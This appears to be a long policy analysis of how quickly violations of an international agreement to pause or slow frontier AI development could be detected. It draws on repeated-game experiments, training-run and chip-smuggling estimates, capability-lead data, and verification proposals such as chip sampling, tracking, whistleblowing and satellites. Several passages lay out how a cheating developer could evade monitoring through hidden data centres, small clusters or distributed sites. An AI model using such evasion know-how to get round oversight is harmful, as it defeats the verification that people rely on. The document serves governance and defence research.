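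| Average length of a game | Mean cooperation, known end | Mean cooperation, random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 66% | 67% |
| 20 seconds | 63% | 52% |

These figures are the share of time that individual players spent cooperating over all 23 games. In later games with a known 60-second end, the median was 91%, in line with Friedman and Oprea's results.

Bigoni and colleagues found more cooperation when players knew when the game would end than when they didn't, and in games with a known end, players learned to defect later as they gained experience. In the 60-second games with a known end, cooperation broke down about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only about 7 seconds before it in the last five. Earlier experiments with separate rounds had found less cooperation with a known end, and players in them learned to defect sooner with experience. The standard argument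 also predicts less cooperation with a known end, because players can reason backwards from the last moment.

In the short games with a random end, players cooperated only about half the time, less than a model would allow. A random end works like discounting, so the repeated-game condition from the earlier section applies. With these payoffs and an average length of 20 seconds, players could in theory sustain cooperation with a lag of up to about 14 seconds. Those who faced a defector from the start took only about 1.6 seconds on average to defect in return.

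Bigoni and colleagues attribute this to slow learning. If a game happens to end after a few seconds, the defector earns more than the other player, and some players conclude that defecting pays. The researchers also ran games with the same varied lengths but told players each length in advance. They found that the unpredictable end slowed the growth of cooperation more than the variation in length did.

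A lag short enough to pass the incentive test therefore makes cooperation possible without making it likely, as in Gan's model.

### When the evidence is noisy

In both experiments, players saw their partner's choices accurately. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) studied what happens when they don't. The game had separate rounds, with a 10% chance of ending after each. In one version, players saw what their partner had done. In the other two, they saw only a signal of their partner's choice, which was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals in the public version, while each player in the private version saw only the signal about their partner. The private version resembles Stigler's problem of firms that can't observe each other's price cuts.

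Theorists regard cooperation as very difficult to sustain with private signals, because a player who retaliates after a bad signal may be punishing someone who saw nothing wrong. In an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, players with private signals nevertheless cooperated about as often as those with accurate information. They did so by becoming more lenient, not retaliating after a single bad signal. Aoyagi and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber also found more lenient strategies under noisy public information, and no clear difference in the level of cooperation. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama, however, players with less accurate private signals cooperated less.

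These results suggest that false alarms are less dangerous than they looked in the repeated-game calculation, which assumed that every report starts a permanent race. With a 10% error rate, an honest partner produces two bad signals in a row only 1% of the time, while a persistent cheater does so 81% of the time. But waiting for the second signal delays the response by at least one more round, which could do a lot of harm if the cheater keeps its head start.

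Aoyagi and colleagues did not vary the delay, and Friedman and Oprea did not add noise, so neither experiment shows how delay and noise combine. In theory they interact. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit on how strong the incentives to cooperate can be, which depends on both the precision of monitoring and the players' discounting.

The victim also has to be able to retaliate against the particular player who cheated. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which players met a different member of a small group every round. Cooperation broke down even though it was theoretically possible. A pact among many developers could have a similar weakness if nobody can tell who broke it.

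### An AI race in which every move is visible

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) presented a game explicitly as a technology race. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research volunteers, and 340 people completed the experiment. The analysed sample had an average age of 28.5 and was 44% South African.

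Each participant played a company racing against one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had moved farther won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

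Players who won or tied a race could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han varied only that maximum. After every round, participants saw their competitor's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position. Everyone therefore found out about an Unsafe choice after one round, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether a longer detection lag would have changed their behaviour.

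Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted a difference between the two higher levels and found none. The rate at 90% is surprisingly high, given that two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect only 6.8. In the researchers' model, Unsafe choices almost disappear at that level if players reliably adopt whatever pays best, but the model fits the data best when players behave far more randomly.

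Players still had a strong incentive to cheat a little. In a nine-round race against a competitor who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win by half a step with a setback risk of only 10%, even at the highest maximum risk. Under the paper's payoffs, cheating once would be worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout.

The competitor's last move was the best predictor of what a participant did next. If the competitor had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the participant would also choose it roughly doubled. This fits the models' assumption that a party that discovers cheating will cheat in return, although Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they measured an association and did not isolate a cause.

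The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both participants had chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 27% or 34%, depending on whether the analysis accounted for the participant's first move. Only the larger estimate was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.048, against 0.113 for the other). After rounds in which a participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimates were reversed, with those ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on them.

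### From one-minute games to AI agreements

Nobody has shown that these results depend only on the delay's share of the whole game, and Friedman and Oprea list longer and shorter games among the things that future studies should test. If only that share mattered, the 15-second delay at which cooperation failed would correspond to nine months of a 36-month pause, and the one-second delay to about 18 days.

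More importantly, cheating in the games of Friedman and Oprea and of Bigoni and colleagues left no lasting lead. Once the partner responded, both players earned R from an equal position. This is the favourable case in the models of late discovery, where cooperation survives only much shorter lags if the lead lasts. Participants in the AI race kept the steps they gained, but the delay in that experiment never changed. An experiment that combined a lasting lead with different delays would be much more informative about AI agreements.

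In Friedman and Oprea's continuous games, pairs eventually returned to mutual cooperation after 85% of the defections that occurred before the last ten seconds. Most of these defections changed the defector's earnings by less than a cent. Cheating on an AI agreement may be harder to undo, because even if a developer stops a forbidden training run, its rivals can't easily make it give up what it has learned.

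Each player in Friedman and Oprea's experiment earned only 50 cents from a full game of mutual cooperation. Friedman and Oprea attribute the high cooperation at short delays to people's willingness to pass up small gains. A company or government with a great deal at stake, and with staff to work out its best move, might not pass up a gain of 2%. It might then behave more like the calculating players of standard theory, who cooperate less when they know the end date.

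The players also had practice. Friedman and Oprea's main figures exclude 12 games in which players were still learning, and in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment cooperative strategies became more common with experience. The parties to a first AI agreement would have no practice rounds, and they might not get a second attempt if the first failed.

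## Training-run length, capability leads and the deadline for detection

The values of the response window W have so far come from examples and models, but measurements give some idea of the real ones. If the other parties want to stop a violator before it has a new model, W can't be longer than a training run. If they only want to keep it from getting too far ahead, W depends on how large a lead they can tolerate, and the leads AI developers have held are a guide to that.

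### How long a hidden run would take

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. A chip spends part of its time waiting for data, so a run achieves only a fraction of the chip's maximum speed. That fraction is the utilisation, and

run time = total operations / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation).

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would be slightly larger than the estimate for Grok 3, the largest run known in mid-2025 according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI (Berg and Ho, 2025). At 40% utilisation, it would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 29 days on 500,000 of them.

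A larger cluster finishes a training run sooner, so monitors have less time to catch it in progress. If they have a 10% chance of discovering a run each month, they catch a 145-day run before it ends about 40% of the time and a 29-day run about 10% of the time. With developer A's two-month response delay, the 29-day run would end before anyone could stop it, even if monitors detected it on the first day.

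Smuggling estimates suggest how many chips a cheater could hide. Trade data for 2024 and 2025, analyzed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, are consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At Berg and Ho's price for computing power, $3 billion buys about 66,000 chips of the kind in the example, and they would take about 219 days to complete the training run. These figures only indicate the scale, because nobody has shown that the smuggled chips are in one place or work together.

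A state could also finish a training run faster than any of its companies. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American AI chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which would cut the 145-day run to between 29 and 36 days. China has less computing power to pool. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger alone would need about 14 months for a run that takes Colossus 2 a month.

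These times shrink as computing power grows and algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a cheater's stock of chips grew at that rate, the 145-day run would take 58 days if it started a year later. Better algorithms also cut the operations needed for a given capability about threefold each year. With both trends, a cheater starting a year later could match the original model in 19 days. Algorithms would presumably improve more slowly during a pause.

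Ordinary frontier training runs last months. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at release, and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. For notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, it found slower growth, by a factor of 1.2 a year.

A developer that waits a few months can start a training run with better chips and algorithms, so extending a run beyond a certain length leaves it behind a shorter run that started later. Epoch AI estimates that length at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027. After that, developers who want bigger runs will need more chips.

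If run length grows 1.4 times a year, working backwards from that date gives a little over seven months for late 2026. Anthropic's recent runs seem to be shorter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had built them over about six months. Those runs may have overlapped, and some may have been later stages of training on an existing model.

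The economic limit on the length of a training run would constrain a cheater less. If everyone else has paused, chips and algorithms improve more slowly, so the cheater loses less by choosing a long run. It might then prefer to use 20,000 well-hidden chips for two years rather than 100,000 chips for five months. Monitors would have more time to detect the longer run, but fewer chips to find. They may get some extra time in either case, since developers usually run smaller experiments before a large run. Berg and Ho cite these experiments as one reason even a national project could not scale up as fast as its chips would allow.

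### Before the run ends, before use and after use

Suppose the 145-day run starts on 1 January and ends in late May. If the other parties discover it in April and make the cheater stop, the cheater has an unfinished model, though it may have saved usable copies during the run.

If the other parties discover the cheating in June, when the model is finished but not yet used, the cheater can already copy the model's files. The others can demand that the cheater delete them, but would find it hard to confirm that no copy survives. They can still restart their own development before the cheater has gained anything from the model.

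If the cheating is discovered only after the cheater has used the model for research or cyberattacks, deleting the model's files no longer helps much, because the cheater keeps what it has learned or stolen.

A company that sells a model has to test it and prepare a release, and rivals learn what it has from the release. A developer that wants a model for its own research can start using it the day training ends. AI had meaningful input into the design of OpenAI's latest models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If a cheater mainly wants to speed up its research, it's safest to treat the end of the training run as the deadline for detection.

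### Progress without one long run

This applies to violations that need a large new training run, but many improvements don't need one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI as training a very large text predictor, then using methods that harness its intelligence. One of those methods is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Developers can apply it to models they already have, and can do so in several shorter stages.

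Reinforcement learning drove much of the progress in 2025. Leading systems' scores rose from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and from about 10% to about 25% on the mathematics problems of FrontierMath. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that these improvements came largely without larger training runs. Inspectors who looked only for larger runs would have missed most of this progress.

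A detection deadline is even harder to set for secret algorithmic research, because the work has no end date that monitors could use. It consists of many small experiments, any of which might produce a better method, and the developer can apply that method in its next permitted training run.

AI models now do part of that research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes METR as being confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. An inspector who tracked only Anthropic's computing power would therefore have missed it.

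Run length still matters. Pachocki regards progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, as the best guide to how AI is advancing, because the later methods only bring out what pretraining has put into the model. A cheater that avoids large pretraining runs could gain several months from the later methods, but if he is right, it will eventually have less for them to bring out.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

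The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of 37 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's two-point deficit equaled less than two months of progress.

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. A rival that takes over after seven weeks was at most seven weeks behind, at least as measured by releases.

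A single score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on the software engineering benchmarks, by 167 to 164, and software engineering may matter more for AI research. The size of such small leads also depends on how the index is calculated, and Epoch AI changed its method in November.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is longer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so this lag measures how long a capability takes to become available to everyone. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This estimate covers only cyber tasks, and a country's best closed model may be ahead of its best open one.

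Estimates of the gap between the United States and China fall in a similar range. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it claimed the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Gan based his model on the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months.

All these comparisons depend on when companies publish their models, and a company can finish a model long before then. Suppose American models appear four months before equally capable Chinese ones, but the American company holds each model for three months before publishing it and the Chinese company for one. The Chinese company is then six months behind in development, two months more than the gap in public scores.

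### What the companies hold back

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed the models from 16 February to 16 March. According to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, none of them was significantly more capable than the best that companies had publicly documented by 19 May. The public could therefore read about models of similar capability two to three months after the assessment.

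A "documented" model had not necessarily been released. Anthropic, for example, had described its Mythos model but was still withholding it from the public in April. Any company could also leave METR's study without public notice or have non-public details removed, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. Its report is therefore better evidence of how far internal models were ahead of public ones than of how far the companies were ahead of each other.

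By autumn, Anthropic's internal models had moved further ahead. The three models above finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. All were still unreleased when METR reported on 5 November, so Anthropic had held the oldest for at least three months. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up apart from one jump with Mythos, but that the internal models make this argument hard to defend.

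Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's evidence on this gap as the reason for the hidden period in their pacing model. If rivals learn about a company's progress only from its releases, they discover a violation only after the training run and the holding period have ended. With a 145-day run and three months of holding, the detection lag is nearly eight months. A 29-day run that produced the same model would reduce the lag to about four months.

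### Head starts set against the measured leads

The table shows the head start for four detection lags, assuming the response is immediate. It also shows how much the time horizon would grow during each head start. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The growth figures assume that the time horizon doubles every 129 days, which is Globaia's figure for METR's data up to April 2026.

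| Detection lag | Head start at half pace | Growth in time horizon | Head start under a full pause | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 months | 1.1 times | 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.3 times | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.6 times | 6 months | 2.7 times |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2.7 times | 12 months | 7.1 times |

Among the leading American companies, a stay at the top typically lasts seven weeks. If an agreement halves the pace of development, a three-month lag gives a cheater about as large a lead as companies often gain from one good release. Under a full pause, the same lag gives it almost twice that lead. To keep the lead below seven weeks, detection and response together would have to take less than 3.2 months at half pace and less than 1.6 months under a pause.

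There is more time to detect cheating between the United States and China, provided the leader complies and the follower cheats. To catch up, a follower three to six months behind would need a detection lag at least that long under a pause, or twice that long if the agreement halves the pace of development. It would need longer still if it relies on copying the leader, as in Gan's model. If the leader cheats instead, its lead grows, and a six-month detection lag under a pause would turn a six-month lead into a twelve-month one.

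The table's growth figures are less reliable than its figures in months. METR's highest time-horizon estimate in April 2026 was about 17 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too easy for the best models, so all the growth in the table would be beyond the range METR can measure well. The doubling time is also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days for models released since 2024, and at that rate a six-month head start would multiply the time horizon by about four instead of 2.7.

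In actual work, the gain may be much smaller. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's measurements with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers, which Naam thinks makes models look better than they are at messy work. A government deciding how much a rival's head start matters should probably care more about performance on messy work than about benchmark scores.

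The table also assumes that the cheater develops at normal full speed, but a state that pooled its companies' chips could go faster. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that pooling alone would bring the growth of American training runs forward by about a year, and that a project with spending on the scale of the Apollo programme could bring it forward by two. A long detection lag would then allow a larger head start than the table shows.

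### How large a lead would be decisive

So far no AI developer has turned a lead of a few months into a lasting advantage. In April 2026, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos because it could attack computer networks, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. The British government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Transformer describes GPT-5.5 as similar to Mythos at cyberattacks, though slightly worse. With rivals this close, a head start of one or two months looks like ordinary variation.

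However, that record comes from an open race, in which the followers develop at full speed. Under an agreement, they wait while the cheater advances. They also copy less, because they can't learn from a secret model's outputs. Anthropic evidently believes its methods would help its rivals. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the November report was made public, and described this as protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

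The main reason to fear a small lead is that better AI models speed up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, based on internal data and about 15 interviews with the company's staff. The models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's guess at about 80%. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

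If other developers' research speeds up in the same way as the leader's when they reach the same level, a follower three months behind would stay three months behind. But each month would contain more progress, so the capability gap between their models would grow. If research speed doubles every year, a three-month lead amounts to twice as much capability after one year and four times as much after two. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a developer three months behind would have made only half as much progress as the leader by the time the leader finished.

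A small lead could also matter because some abilities appear suddenly. OpenAI tracks how well its models predict text using log-perplexity, a score where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, but OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics only below 0.8. After it upgraded a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began to arrive one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal. A cheater with a short lead could therefore be the first to get an ability that the other parties haven't prepared for.

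Before the November report, sceptics could reply that nobody had measured a sustained acceleration caused by AI. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Epoch AI had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer. A new type of model can speed up progress even if AI isn't helping with AI research.

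That reply is weaker now, but METR's result is uncertain. Its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the data, and the figure was only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explains this difference by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that statement gave a central estimate of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low.

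Anthropic employees' own estimates are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up their work. Those who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. But the company as a whole was moving about twice as fast. Either the employees overestimate the effect or most of it is lost before it reaches the finished model. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

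The predictions of OpenAI's models also improved much faster in 2026 than before, but OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. If the same is true of other developers, a cheater would gain less from using its secret model for research than METR's figures suggest.

On this evidence, a lead of one or two months probably isn't decisive yet, since developers have repeatedly gained and lost leads of that size. Leads of six months or more are much harder to judge, because no leading company has recently had one over all its rivals, at least in public. Such leads are also becoming more valuable. If Anthropic's doubled pace is real and other developers reach it, three months of full-speed development now produce as much progress as six months did before October 2025.

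The parties do not have to agree on how large a lead is decisive, but the most worried of them will insist on the shortest deadline. A government that considers a three-month lead decisive needs detection and response to take less than three months in total under a full pause, or less than six if research continues at half pace. Both deadlines shorten as research speeds up.

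## How soon a violation by an AI developer would be found

Nobody has monitored an agreement to limit AI development, so it is unclear whether monitors could meet a deadline of about three months for finding a violation. The evidence consists of monitoring proposals, most of which include no estimate of how long detection would take, and a few incidents from 2026 in which AI companies were slow to notice what their own systems had done.

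### Catching a training run by sampling chips

The first proposal to put numbers on detection came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a large language model of the time). It would work as follows:

1. At random moments, each AI chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and stores a digital fingerprint of that copy. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, does this automatically.
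2. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints.
3. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce a record of the training run behind it, including the data and settings.
4. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of the training to check the record, and tells the inspectors only whether the developer passed.

A single chip can expose a whole run, so inspectors need to examine only enough chips to be fairly sure of picking one that took part. The number follows from four steps:

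1. If a run uses k of a country's N declared chips, a randomly chosen chip has a chance k/N of having taken part.
2. If each chip saves f copies a day on average, the chance that it has saved at least one after t days of the run is 1 − e^(−ft).
3. Each chip examined therefore exposes the run with probability x = (k/N)(1 − e^(−ft)).
4. Inspectors who examine n chips catch the run with probability p = 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ, so they need n to be at least ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − x).

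Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 100,000 of them for the 145-day run from the previous section. Each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the rate in Shavit's own examples. After 30 days, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one copy, so each chip that inspectors pick has a 9.5% chance of exposing the run. If they examine 24 chips, they have a 90% chance of catching it.

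The table shows how many chips inspectors need to examine at other inspection intervals. Examining that many gives the next inspection a 90% chance of catching a run that started just after the previous inspection.

| Time between inspections | Chips to examine each time | Chips to examine per year |
|---|---|---|
| 145 days | 22 | 55 |
| 1 month | 24 | 288 |
| 1 week | 45 | 2,340 |
| 1 day | 241 | 88,000 |

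In this example, even daily inspections would need fewer than 90 inspectors if, as Shavit expects, each can check at least 1,000 chips a year. Weekly inspections would probably expose the run with more than four months left, although checking the training records would take up some of that time.

If the cheater uses 500,000 chips and finishes in 29 days, inspectors who come weekly need to examine only eight chips for the same chance of catching the run. Inspectors who come monthly are almost certain to catch it, but they may arrive after it has ended. If the cheater instead uses 20,000 chips for two years, examining 24 chips a month gives a 37% chance of catching the run in the first month and about a 91% chance within five months. Shavit shows more generally that using fewer chips for longer barely improves a cheater's chance of never being caught, because a longer run allows more inspections.

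These figures assume that any large new run is forbidden, as under a full pause. Shavit mainly considers agreements that limit the size of a run. Under those, a copy saved early in a run does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the limit. His scheme therefore aims to catch only runs that reach at least twice the limit, with a 90% chance of catching them within 30 days of the run's end. If the 145-day run reaches exactly twice the limit, it crosses the limit halfway through, so the target allows a detection lag of about 100 days. Inspectors can shorten this lag by setting a lower threshold and sampling throughout the run.

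Small runs in a large stock of chips are much harder to find. A run of 10²⁵ operations could occupy as few as 105 chips for a year. Shavit estimated that catching such a run anywhere among ten million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The scheme also depends on safeguards that are not yet in place. Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips in use by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Nobody has proved that a developer could not fake a training record. The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

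### What later studies changed

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues doubt that inspectors could rely on the chips' own security features. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' products, and fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. They therefore describe six layers of verification, only one of which depends on the chips' security features. Two use separate devices, which either record the data passing between chips or measure physical signs of their activity, such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

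The separate devices could go into existing data centres, and inspectors could vet them more easily than the chips. But precise monitoring might require one device for every AI chip, and a small violation could still fall within the measurements' margin of error.

Baker and colleagues also explain why good monitoring of declared data centres is not enough. A cheater will choose the route that monitors watch least well, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that route's. If monitors have a 90% chance each month of catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre but only a 5% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a rational cheater will build a hidden one, and detection will take 20 months on average.

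Researchers disagree about how soon the new devices could be ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort (their summary of what would become possible assumes five). Their scheme needs special hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 article about the AI Futures Project's proposal, puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away. Until then, as Scher and Thiergart point out, more physical access can often make up for the missing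 technology.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers forbidden research, which is harder to find. He cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, Nvidia AI chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so a secret research group eventually needs more chips to test its methods. Monitors then have a better chance of finding the group, but the violation may already be many months old.

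Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on research but does not estimate how long any of them would take to reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues leave the parties to choose how often to check. Shavit's target is the only delay in the table given as a number.

| Source of information | When it arrives | Readiness | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling chips in declared data centres | At each inspection | Needs secure logging on the chips | Up to 30 days after a run ends, with a 90% chance (Shavit) |
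| Separate monitoring devices in declared data centres | As often as the parties check | One to five years away | No known estimate |
| Counting and tracking chips | At each count | Inspectors could start now | No known estimate |
| Satellites and intelligence | Irregularly | Already in use | No known estimate |
| Whistleblowers | When someone decides to report | Needs little preparation | No known estimate |
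| Evaluators inside companies | Daily, if they work there full time | Tried for a few weeks at a time | No known estimate |

### Chips that nobody declares

A developer that wants to avoid monitored data centres needs chips that inspectors do not know about. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could prevent developers from getting them by checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture until destruction. By the same sampling formula, if a tenth of a country's declared chips are missing, checking 22 at random gives inspectors a 90% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. These checks can also expose preparations for a violation, because the chips disappear before the training run starts.

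Tracking works best for new chips, since only a few factories make them. Existing chips are much harder to locate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power. Manufacturers' sales records would probably list the wrong owner for many of these chips.

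The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly because most are in enormous data centres and partly through sales records. Each country would then assume that the other had hidden the remaining 1.5% and was using them to develop military AI. The group calculates that such a project would have so little computing power that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040. The agreement could therefore achieve its main aims before a covert project succeeded.

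In the group's scenario, the covert project has computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The group is very confident that lie detectors and better monitoring would reveal any such project by 2040. It thinks discovery is very likely even without them, but is less sure of that. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects when they wrote the plan.

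The estimate of a decade is the time a covert project would need to gain a decisive advantage over countries with hundreds of times as many chips. But if those 500,000 chips worked together, they could complete the 29-day run described above. If everyone else has stopped training and a single secret run could be decisive, monitors have about a month to find it.

A cheater might also spread its chips over many small sites. MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, proposed an agreement in 2025 and examined this threat to it in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). It found that such a network could evade the original rules, so it tightened the definition of a cluster that owners must register. The change would nearly double a cheater's costs and force it to use five times as many sites. MIRI argues that a network of tens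 of thousands of sites, each needing visits from technicians, would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

That seems plausible, but it leaves open how soon anyone would discover the network. The Soviet biological weapons programme also employed many people, and Western governments took 14 years to learn how large it was.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods. Satellites can spot a large new data centre while it is still under construction, before any violation there. But they do not show what the chips are computing, and they could miss a site that looks like an ordinary building. Harack and colleagues also think that a state can learn only the broad outline of another state's computing unless that state cooperates. Intelligence agencies may find out more by intercepting messages or recruiting an insider, but nobody can count on that happening by a particular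 date.

### How long insiders stay silent

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects. Whistleblowing can start quickly because it needs no new technology. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for whistleblowers and their families could protect those who report on their own governments.

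How soon someone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, whatever the others do. If 287 people know, the chance that somebody reports it within a year is 94%, and the average wait is about four months. If 30 people know, the chance drops to 26% and the average wait rises to more than three years.

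A cheater has good reason to keep the group small and to choose loyal people, whose chance of reporting the violation may be well below 1%. A project needs fewer engineers if AI models do most of the research, although people may still have to build and maintain the data centre. Whistleblowing may therefore take longer during a period when a secret lead is also becoming more valuable.

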